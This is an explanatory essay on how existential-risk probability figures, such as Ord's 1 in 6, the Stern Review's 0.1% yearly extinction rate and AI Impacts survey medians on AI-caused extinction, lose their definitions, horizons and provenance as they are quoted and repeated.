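# How probability estimates of existential risk are quoted, repeated and traced to their sources

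## What a quoted risk estimate consists of

An existential risk estimate is a probability that a person or group attaches to an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some estimates concern one hazard, such as nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others cover all hazards together. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters produce estimates, and politicians, journalists, campaigners and other researchers repeat them, often in half a sentence. These repeated figures, or quoted estimates, are usually missing some of the information needed to know exactly what they mean.

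Probably the most familiar estimate is 1 in 6, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in his 2020 book *The Precipice* as the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An Australian minister repeated it in a public lecture in May 2026. The text of the lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), defines extinction as the "complete loss of our species" and then credits Ord with odds of 1 in 6 for "such a catastrophe" over the coming century, although Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction.

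A reader needs seven facts to know what 1 in 6 means: the outcome it covers, the horizon (the period in which the outcome might happen), the condition (anything the estimator took as given), whose judgement it is, which statistic it is (a median, a mean, a share of respondents), the method behind it, and its date.

### Seven facts behind one number

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, explains that this takes in extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that never ends. Extinction is therefore only part of the 1 in 6, and the number alone doesn't show how large a part. (The minister does allow, later in the lecture, that a catastrophe which permanently rules out recovery could count too.)

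Estimates for different outcomes are easily confused because the terms are used loosely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, limits itself to scenarios that bear on extinction and then uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. People in AI quote figures for p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees gave odds of 50-50 for a less severe outcome still. Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the original wording, which gives the odds that "our present civilisation on earth will survive" to the end of the century. When the interviewer in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called these odds of survival, Rees replied that they were odds for civilisation, and that it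 was unlikely everyone would die. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, gives the general rule that the probability of a catastrophe depends on its severity, so anyone who quantifies the probability has to account for the severity.

Ord's figure covers the period to about 2120. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the page for a podcast interview, gets the outcome roughly right but describes humanity's future as at risk of "being extinguished this century", which ends twenty years earlier. Some figures have no time horizon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reproduces a question from a 2023 survey, which asked AI researchers how probable it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The question has no end date,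 so one respondent may have had 2050 in mind and another the year 3000.

Conditions are harder to spot. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, lists three figures that the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave in a single interview for humanity's chance of not surviving AI: 33%, 40% and 50%. The 50% was for an AI that is "actually superintelligent" and the 40% for AI in general. An estimate can also depend on what people do about the danger. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally read estimates as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they add that economic development can also make global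 systems more fragile. The words "1 in 6" don't show whether Ord made this kind of assumption.

Ord's 1 in 6 is his own judgement, but it isn't always clear whose judgement an estimate reflects. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models and got a median answer of 10.0%. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers likely echo published human opinion. A headline about what AI systems think of AI risk may therefore repeat researchers' own views.

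One person's estimate gives a single number to quote, but a group's estimates give several, which can be far apart. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raises the mean without affecting the median. Both statistics are correct, as is the statement that half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or more, which restates the median as a share. Ranges are distorted more when they are quoted. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites a study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia with a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year, the ends of which differ by a factor of 7,000. Rowe and Beard write that policy makers and journalists tend to turn such a range into a single prediction by taking its middle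 or one of its ends.

Ord's estimates are personal judgements formed after surveying the evidence. He warned readers that they show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. His 1 in 10 for AI could therefore mean anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even this margin as surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The date of an estimate matters because the risks change after it is made. *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after the book came out, covers about five years of changes to the risks, because the book's text had to be final long before publication. A speaker who applies Ord's number to "the coming century" in 2026 also shifts the period it covers by six years.

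### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The seven facts don't establish what kind of probability the estimate is. On the frequentist view, a probability describes how often something happens over many trials. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, illustrates this with weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 1 in 6 chance of rain is doing well if it rains after about one in six such announcements. An extinction forecast can't be checked this way because extinction can happen only once.

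Most figures for existential risk are degrees of belief, which is how the Bayesian view defines probability. A person starts with an initial probability, called a prior, and revises it using Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, but it largely determines the result when evidence is sparse, which Beard and colleagues point out is the normal situation with existential risk.

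Stern gives two estimates of the risk from asteroids. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Ord's figure is 1 in a million. Stern presents both as extinction risks, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction, so part of the gap may come from the definitions.

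Stern concludes that Ord's numbers might still rank the hazards usefully, but that nobody has grounds for calling the values themselves correct. That conclusion concerns accuracy, or how close a figure comes to the truth. Provenance is separate from accuracy and covers where a figure came from, how somebody produced it and who has passed it on. Quoting a wild guess exactly does not make it more accurate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful, and how carefully people quote the forecasts has no bearing on that argument. A figure that might be accurate can also be impossible to trace. Beard and colleagues found several sources citing a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for a quantified existential risk, but Pisani never published the paper and they could find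 no version online, so a reader has no way to learn what the figure was an estimate of. For most existential risks, people can check a figure's provenance but not its accuracy.

### From yearly risk to century risk

Some authors state a risk per year and others per century, and one formula converts between them. Suppose the risk has the same value p every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The century risk P is whatever remains:

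P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

If p = 0.2%, then 0.998^100 is about 0.819 and P is about 18.1%. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it also counts catastrophes that an earlier one would have ruled out. The error is trivial for tiny risks and grows with p. At 1% a year, the formula gives 63%, while multiplication gives 100%.

The 0.2% figure is real, and Aird quotes it from a 2016 paper by Simpson, who called it a "global catastrophic risk". Beard and colleagues report that the same paper gives a 20% probability that humanity will not survive the next century. The 20% may just be rounding, but replacing global catastrophe with non-survival changes the outcome being estimated. Aird flags a similar change in the appendix to their review.

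Aird used the formula to put estimates of total risk on a common scale. The philosopher John Leslie had put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent", which becomes a 6.89% risk in Aird's century column. The arithmetic is right, but it turns a loose remark about five hundred years into a figure for one century with two decimal places. The same column includes Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, Rees's for the end of present civilisation and a forecasting site's for zero living humans, and the mean for the column is given as 18.20%. Aird warns that most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing, but readers won't see that warning if the mean is quoted alone.

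The formula also works for other periods, with the number of years in place of 100. If the risk is the same every year, Ord's 1 in 6 for a hundred years comes to about 14% for the eighty years from 2020 to 2100, so quoting 1 in 6 as the risk for "this century" overstates it somewhat.

But the risk may well be uneven. A 1 in 6 risk over a century could come from 0.18% in every year, or from 1.8% a year for one dangerous decade and nothing afterwards. Over a thousand years, the steady risk adds up to 84%, while the dangerous decade still gives 17%. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines the idea that humanity is in such a dangerous period now and that risk will fall afterwards. Thorstad argues that, across a range of modelling assumptions, high estimates of risk weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is as dangerous as this one, a humanity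 that survives this century will probably not last long anyway. The same "1 in 6" can therefore support opposite conclusions about the value of reducing risk, depending on how the risk changes over time, which the number doesn't specify.

### Where the figures come from

A figure's origin is the earliest document or statement in which someone produced it rather than repeated it. Origins vary considerably in type.

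Extrapolation starts from past events. For asteroids or eruptions, a researcher counts how often they have happened and derives a yearly probability. For an event without precedent, the researcher has to extend a trend from smaller events. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, uses terrorism to show how fragile this is. Researchers had compiled over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, with a clear statistical pattern linking the number of deaths to the frequency of attacks. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the pattern held across three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. A very slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

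Models break an unprecedented event into steps and multiply the probability of each step, given the ones before it. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident in influenza research starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A few authors rely on abstract argument alone. Simpson's figure comes from the "doomsday argument", an inference from the position of present-day people in the sequence of all humans to how long humanity is likely to last.

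Some quoted estimates are one person's judgement, which can rest on years of study or on very little. Aird records that the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and called the figure "kind of a random number".

Surveys pool many such judgements, and the form of the question can matter more than the choice of respondents. titotal quotes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. (A few lines below the quotation, titotal gives the new figure as 1 in 30 million, which was the answer for extinction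 caused by AI. It takes very little distance for a number to change its subject.)

Structured elicitation is meant to improve judgements before anyone pools them. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator questions a panel of experts in rounds, shows them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and lets them revise. Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had put a number on existential risk. In a recent Delphi study on a related subject, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be under two scenarios. The estimates cover five years, so they can't be used as estimates of risk over a century.

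In their review, Beard and colleagues catalogued 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them. Of the sources (66 according to the review's text), 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or of other people, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The reviewers want people to distinguish good elicitation of expert opinion from bad, but they don't object to expert opinion itself, which many sciences use successfully.

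Rowe and Beard complain mainly about repetition. They write that researchers in the field still frequently invoke claims that rest on poor use of a method, although more robust estimates exist, and repeat some bad or even discredited science, both in academic papers and in public. They discuss R. W. Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, which existential risk researchers cite widely. It is higher than most other estimates, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. The complaint deserves some weight because Rowe and Beard both worked in the field, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But it is still their judgement of a literature they had read closely, and they did not count how often anyone repeated the weak figures or the better ones.

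## How assumptions and tolerance limits come to be quoted as estimates

Some widely quoted extinction figures began as modelling assumptions or tolerance limits. A modelling assumption is a number an author puts into a calculation to make it work, without claiming to have measured or estimated it. A tolerance limit is the highest risk somebody is willing to accept. Both are expressed as probabilities, so either one looks like an estimate when it is quoted without explanation.

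The best-documented case is a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. It comes from the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, which the economist Nicholas Stern (not the Stern who questioned Ord's 1 in 6) wrote for the British government in 2006. For ten years the number mainly interested people who debated discount rates. In the spring of 2016, journalists used it to report that people are more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

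### Why the Stern Review needed an extinction rate

Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit goes to people who will live decades or centuries later. Economists compare the two by discounting, giving future benefits less weight than present ones. They do this partly because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The other part of the discount, the pure rate of time preference, gives less weight to people's welfare simply because it comes later.

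Stern saw almost no ethical case for that second part. His one exception was that humanity might die out, leaving nobody to enjoy the benefits, so he set the pure rate at 0.1% a year.

If the chance of extinction is δ in every year, the chance that anyone is alive to benefit after t years is (1 − δ)^t, and the model gives welfare in year t that weight. At 0.1%, welfare a century from now counts for about 90% as much as welfare today, compared with about 13% at a pure rate of 2%. Discounting also keeps the totals finite. Without it, a benefit that recurs every year forever adds up to infinity, and so does a benefit half as large, so their totals can't be used to rank them. At 0.1%, the recurring benefit is worth 1/0.001, or a thousand times its yearly value.

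The Stern Review's model would have worked with any small positive number in place of 0.1%. The choice still mattered, because a discount rate based on extinction should bear some relation to the chance of extinction, and because the Review drew policy conclusions from the model. But the 0.1% is an input that the model doesn't test. It also covers extinction from any cause, so it isn't the probability that climate change would kill everyone.

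A higher extinction rate makes the future count for less, which weakens the case for cutting emissions. Anyone arguing for cuts therefore has good reason to choose a high rate, to avoid being accused of rigging the result. But when that rate is quoted outside the model, a cautious assumption becomes an alarming forecast. In Britain, about 0.8% of people die in an ordinary year. If an annual extinction rate of 0.1% were a real estimate, human extinction would make up more than a tenth of a typical Briton's chance of dying in the next twelve months. That might be true, but such a startling claim would need evidence.

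### From "suggested" to "estimate"

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, brought the number to a wider audience. The Global Challenges Foundation published the report in 2016, and it covered more than extinction. Gizmodo quotes its definition of a global catastrophic risk, which includes events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm.

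Peter Sandman's *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, wrote it on 10 May 2016 for Faye Flam, a journalist preparing an article on the controversy for Bloomberg News. According to Sandman, the main text credited the Stern Review with having "suggested" a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%. He considers this technically accurate but misleading. Economists do suggest discount rates, meaning that they propose them, but a "suggested" chance of extinction sounds like a tentative finding.

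The report also printed a short extract in large type on a page of its own. The first sentence of the extract repeated the line about Stern. The second began "If this estimate is correct" and said that, for "a typical person", death in an extinction event is more than five times as likely as death in a car crash. Sandman calls the word "suggested" misleading and the word "estimate" flatly false.

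The "if" allows for the possibility that the estimate is too high or too low, but nobody had made an estimate. A careful reader could take the caveat seriously and still believe that Stern had studied the risk of extinction and arrived at 0.1%.

### The car-crash comparison

The subheading of Robinson Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, published in The Atlantic on 29 April 2016, repeats the pull-quote from "a typical person" onwards and attributes the words to "a new report". The quotation is accurate, but it leaves out the "if" clause just before those words, which states the condition.

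Meyer went further in the body of the article, whose original wording survives in a blog copy titled *the most important report ever human* (2016). He wrote that the Stern Review "estimated a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction every year" and credited the Global Challenges Foundation with estimating a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years. The second figure is the first converted from a year to a century, as Meyer half acknowledged when he added that Stern's "math suggests" it. Readers, however, took it as a separate estimate from a second institution.

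The arithmetic is correct. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, over a century. For cars, Meyer used a yearly death rate of 1 in 9,395 Americans, or about 0.0106%, and a lifetime risk of 1 in 120, or 0.83%. The yearly extinction risk is about 9.4 times the yearly risk from cars. Over a lifetime of 78 years, the extinction risk is 7.5%, about nine times the risk from cars.

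"More than five times" therefore understates the ratio that Meyer's own inputs give. The reason may be that the pull-quote referred to "a typical person", while Meyer wrote of "the average American". Road deaths are more common worldwide than in the United States, so a global comparison would give a smaller ratio.

None of this helps if no evidence supports the 0.1%. The car figure comes from counting deaths, but an economist chose the extinction figure to make a model work. A sceptical reader would naturally check the calculation and find no error in it.

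### Ten days of repetition

Other outlets repeated the story within hours, and most of them changed something. Harthorne (2016), writing for the news site Newser on the same day as The Atlantic, repeated the comparison and defined a "human extinction event" as one that kills 10% or more of the population. This combines the report's definition of a global catastrophe with Stern's number for extinction, so the comparison no longer holds. If the yearly chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity is 0.1%, each person's yearly chance of dying in one is 0.01%, about the same as the risk from cars.

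Meyer correctly wrote that the risk of dying in any global cataclysm is probably higher than the risk of dying in an extinction. It must be, because the first category includes the second. The mistake comes from quoting the number for one category with the definition of the other.

On 1 May, HughPickens.com summarised Meyer's article for the technology site Slashdot in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*. In the summary, the foundation "estimates" a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction through climate change or accidental nuclear war, and Stern is not credited. The figure was originally Stern's background allowance for every possible cause, and the foundation had only published a report quoting it.

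Three days later, Geier (2016) published *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* in Fortune. Geier still mentioned Stern but wrote that the review's authors "believe there is a 0.1% chance" of an extinction event in any given year. He also converted the 1 in 120 lifetime risk from cars into 1.2%, when it is 0.83%. Symons, in *Existential risk #1* on the bioethics site BioEdge, left out the yearly figure and presented the 9.5% as the report's own figure.

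Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, also for BioEdge, then gave a range, writing that "scientists have suggested" a yearly risk of 0.1%, perhaps as much as 0.2%. He doesn't name the scientists. The upper figure matches the one that Simpson derived from the doomsday argument, also in 2016, so the range may well run from a modelling assumption to the result of an abstract argument. The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?* gives the same range without mentioning any scientists, saying only that "it is estimated".

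Both articles then say that the small probabilities add up to 9.5% over a century. That figure follows from an annual probability of 0.1%, but not from 0.2%, which would give about 18%. The two passages are so similar, even in the order of their points, that one writer probably drew on the other or both drew on a third piece.

### The correction

The challenge came from a Tumblr post. As Sandman tells it, the critic pointed out that Stern had assumed the 0.1% risk of extinction for a modelling exercise, as part of a philosophical discussion of how much weight to give future generations, and had never offered it as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project answered with an "Errata" post that accepted the substance of the criticism and linked to the critic. The two sides agreed on how the distortion had happened but disagreed about how deliberate it was.

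All this happened in little more than a week. Flam was already asking Sandman about the controversy on 4 May, the day Fortune published, and Cook reported the authors' retreat on 8 May.

The authors conceded that the number was a modelling assumption and that they should have made this clearer. They did state plainly elsewhere in the report that nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction robustly, so they weren't trying to pass off a precise forecast. But that is a weak defence of the pull-quote, because pull-quotes are for people who won't read the rest. Anyone who did read the rest would have found that the most prominent sentence in the document contradicted this caution.

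Sandman thinks the authors did about as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that their main point still holds, since people wear seat belts against an unlikely crash and could take precautions against unlikely catastrophes too. The headline depended on extinction being likelier than a crash, but the argument for precautions doesn't.

The Atlantic changed its text at the authors' request and added a note saying that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The correction is unusually clear, but it misstates the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year. As Sandman points out, the right number is .001. A 1% annual chance would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century, so anyone who relied on the correction would have been much further from Stern's figure than someone who relied on the uncorrected article.

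Cook's account of the episode went wrong in a different way, by making the report's mistake sound like an arithmetic error. He repeated the 9.5% figure and called it worth worrying about, then told readers that a mathematician had reviewed the report's "calculations" and that the authors were eating humble pie. A reader who redid the sums and got 9.5% could conclude that the mathematician was wrong.

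Flam's article might have reached people who had seen only the headline, but it never ran. The Bloomberg editors dropped it on 17 May because they judged that the Atlantic story was no longer of much interest to readers. Fortune's piece still carried no correction in the spring of 2026. (Why corrections so often fail is a larger subject, with evidence of its own.)

### Later uses of the 0.1%

The comparison also appears in an undated copy of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk*, which states that the 2016 report "estimates" that an average American is more than five times likelier to die in a human-extinction event than in a car crash. The sentence cites the report's finding but uses Meyer's "average American" where the pull-quote has "a typical person". Small differences in wording often show which source a writer used, and this writer was probably working from The Atlantic or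 something based on it.

Philosophers have also reused the yearly figure. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, discusses whether the chance of extinction undermines longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally. It says that the Stern Review "estimated" the probability of extinction at 0.1% a year. It calculates that if this rate never changed, humanity would have a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. The essay describes the yearly figure as plausible but the long-run results as far too pessimistic, mostly because they assume a constant rate, whereas some dangers may pass.

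That is a sensible criticism of the model, but the 0.1% should be criticized more than it is there, because the number was as much an assumption as the constancy was.

The essay also reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and suggests that a reader might find the two "estimates" equally credible. The effect of weighting them equally depends on the period. If Ng's rate is 0.01% a year, the average chance of survival over 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from Ng's rate. Over a century, the period most people ask about, the average risk of extinction is about 5.3%, and nine-tenths of that comes from Stern's rate, which is a modelling assumption. The essay gives no grounds for preferring either number, and the lower one needs a source as much as the higher one.

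Stern assumed a rate of 0.1% for a stated purpose, which is a much weaker commitment than asserting that 0.1% is the probability of extinction. The number still had some meaning outside his model. Ng's objection only makes sense if the rate was supposed to be roughly realistic, and a government that bases policy on it is relying on it to some extent.

### When the model's output becomes a prediction

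Stern's number was an input to a model, but the same confusion can affect a model's output. Sandman gives an example from 2004, when Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a program called FluAid. The program returned a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the CDC "predicted" from a human pandemic of bird flu.

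Meltzer calculated how many people would die if a pandemic had the characteristics he assumed. The calculation gave no probability that such a pandemic would happen, and no reason to think that bird flu would behave that way if it began to spread among people. Bird flu might have been far deadlier than the mild pandemic in the model, in which case the supposed prediction was too low. The range probably made the result easier to mistake for a forecast, because "2 to 7.4 million" looks as if it already includes the uncertainty, when it showed only how the result varied within the chosen assumptions.

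### A limit quoted as a result

Tolerance limits can be misread in a similar way. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, an earlier publication of the same foundation, reports that Robert Oppenheimer halted the bomb project to have this checked. It says the check resulted in a document called LA-602, which concluded that Teller was wrong but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". LA-602 dates from 1946, the year after the first bombs exploded, so any check that the project waited for must have been an earlier one. The conclusion is a physical argument with a caveat, and the account gives no probability.

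People usually associate the episode with a probability of three in a million. As the story usually goes, the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been higher than roughly three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. On this telling, three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, so a writer who says the scientists "put the risk at three in a million" is reporting his limit as if it were the calculated result.

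The mistake is easy to make, because "slightly lower" places a result just under the limit without giving the figure. But a limit doesn't measure the risk itself. Someone who refuses to board a plane with more than a one in a thousand chance of crashing hasn't estimated the chance that this plane will crash, which may be thousands of times smaller. The story is also second-hand and dates from more than a decade after the decision, so it's weak evidence even for the limit Compton had in mind at the time.

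### Wording that gives the change away

In each of these cases, somebody replaced a verb. Stern assumed a rate, and others wrote that he suggested, estimated, calculated or believed it. Meltzer's program computed what would follow from certain inputs, and reporters wrote that the CDC had predicted it. The number can stay the same, so comparing numbers won't reveal the change. It helps to find the original sentence and check what its author claimed to have done.

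The original usually introduces an assumption with words such as "assume", "suppose", "set" or "for the purposes of", in a passage describing how a calculation works. The signs of a tolerance limit are words such as "acceptable", "at most" or "would not proceed if". In later documents, the phrase "it is estimated" is a reason for suspicion because it leaves out who made the estimate, and there may have been no estimate at all. Naming an institution as the source can obscure this too, as happened when the 0.1% was attributed to the foundation that published the report.

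The number itself is a weaker clue. One would expect a modelling assumption to be a single round figure, with no range, that stays the same every year. But many sincere personal estimates are round too, so such a figure is only a reason to check the source.

Labelling a number as a placeholder or an assumption helps only if people who quote the number repeat the label. Global Challenges described its own probabilities as "placeholder estimates", to be improved later with expert elicitation, simulations and other methods. Someone who quotes them without the word "placeholder" presents them as finished estimates. In Stern's case, an accurate sentence would have been only slightly longer than the misleading one, and very hard to turn into a headline about car crashes: "To discount future welfare, the Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year."

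## What survey results lose when they are restated

Survey figures have firmer origins than Stern's 0.1% because they come from people's answers to a question. That question is usually published, so a reader can compare it with the version of the result that people later repeated.

The best-known survey figure on this subject is that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It goes back to a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. The group wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of them (738 people) took part.

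### The 162 answers behind "half of AI researchers"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the wordings and counts. It covers both the 2022 survey and a larger one from 2023. Three of the 2022 questions mentioned extinction.

The broadest question asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 559 people who answered, the median probability for the worst category was 5%.

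Separate random groups answered two more direct questions. One group, of 149 people, estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median estimate was also 5%. The other group, of 162, estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. Their median estimate was 10%, and this result became famous.

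Restated accurately as a share, the median of 10% means that half of the 162 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that includes disempowerment.

It's also odd that the loss-of-control question got the higher answer. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than that of all of them together. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The figure that spread was the highest of the three medians and came from the narrowest question.

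Medians of 5% and 10% can come from similar sets of answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% on the general question, where 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 10% on the loss-of-control question, where 51% did.

### What each repetition dropped

Several prominent people repeated the figure in March 2023. Ezra Klein, a columnist for The New York Times, quoted the loss-of-control question in full and gave the median reply. Both were accurate, but he did not say how few people had answered.

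Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, used the figure in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Their wording kept the cause and the "or greater" but left out disempowerment. Later that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote an opinion article for The New York Times that mentioned disempowerment in brackets but left out the cause. The article also attributed the answer to half of the more than 700 people surveyed, though most of them were never asked the question.

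Of these omissions, disempowerment probably matters most. A researcher who thinks AI might leave humans alive but permanently powerless could answer 10% while putting extinction at 1%. Nobody can recover the split from the answers. Grace, who has led the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. There is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the result, since some respondents wrote in about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

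The journal article itself shortens the outcome described in these questions. Its section on them is headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and a caption calls them questions "on human extinction". A journalist who took the outcome from the heading would report it incorrectly, even after reading the heading correctly.

The article's text also alternates between "at least" 10% and "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because if 51% of a group had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, but it is exactly 10%.

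### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a year of public argument about AI. This time it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those it reached. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results as a preprint in January 2024, and journalists had to work from that version.

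The new survey added a version of the extinction question with a deadline of 100 years. It also had far more answers to each version:

| What the question asked about | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
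| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The usual one-line summary is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The range covers answers to four questions, so it is not a margin of error. The 38% comes from a question that assumes very advanced AI will exist and mentions extinction only as an example. A worse mistake is to read 38% to 51% as the probability of extinction, which is easy to do because the summary gives one percentage for people and another for risk.

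Writers tend to restate the median as "experts say", which suggests an agreement that wasn't in the survey results. On the broadest question, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least 5%. A writer could truthfully report that most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well, or that most see a real chance of disaster, but either statement alone would give readers a poor idea of what the researchers think.

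Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". At that point, the newest answers anyone could quote were from 2023.

### Which objections survive

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the "half of AI researchers" claim in April 2023 and pointed out that it rested on 162 answers. In January 2024, Scientific American reported that critics thought the 2023 survey's framing and funding leaned towards alarm, and that researchers who disliked such questions had reason not to take part. The *FAQ* replies to objections of both kinds, mostly with evidence from 2023.

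Grace replies that the small number of answers was a result of the survey's design. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts showed most of them to only a random fraction of respondents, so people who weren't shown a question hadn't skipped it. Because the groups were chosen at random, a small one isn't a biased sample of the respondents. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct versions of the question.

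That deals with bias, but 162 is still a small sample. In a random sample of that size, a share of one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If the true share giving at least 10% had been 45%, the median would probably have been 5%, and the famous sentence would not have been written. Mitchell was right that the claim rested on little evidence in early 2023. In the later survey, 661 people were asked the same question and the result was nearly the same, so her objection is now a weak one against the number itself. It is still a good reason not to attribute the 2022 answer to all 738 respondents, because only 311 of them answered either direct version of the question.

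Dropout could also have biased the results if people who found the questions silly gave up partway, leaving the worried ones to finish. Grace responds with a worst case for 2023, when 95% of respondents reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least concerned people, and another 5% of the least concerned had skipped the question, the median would still be 5%.

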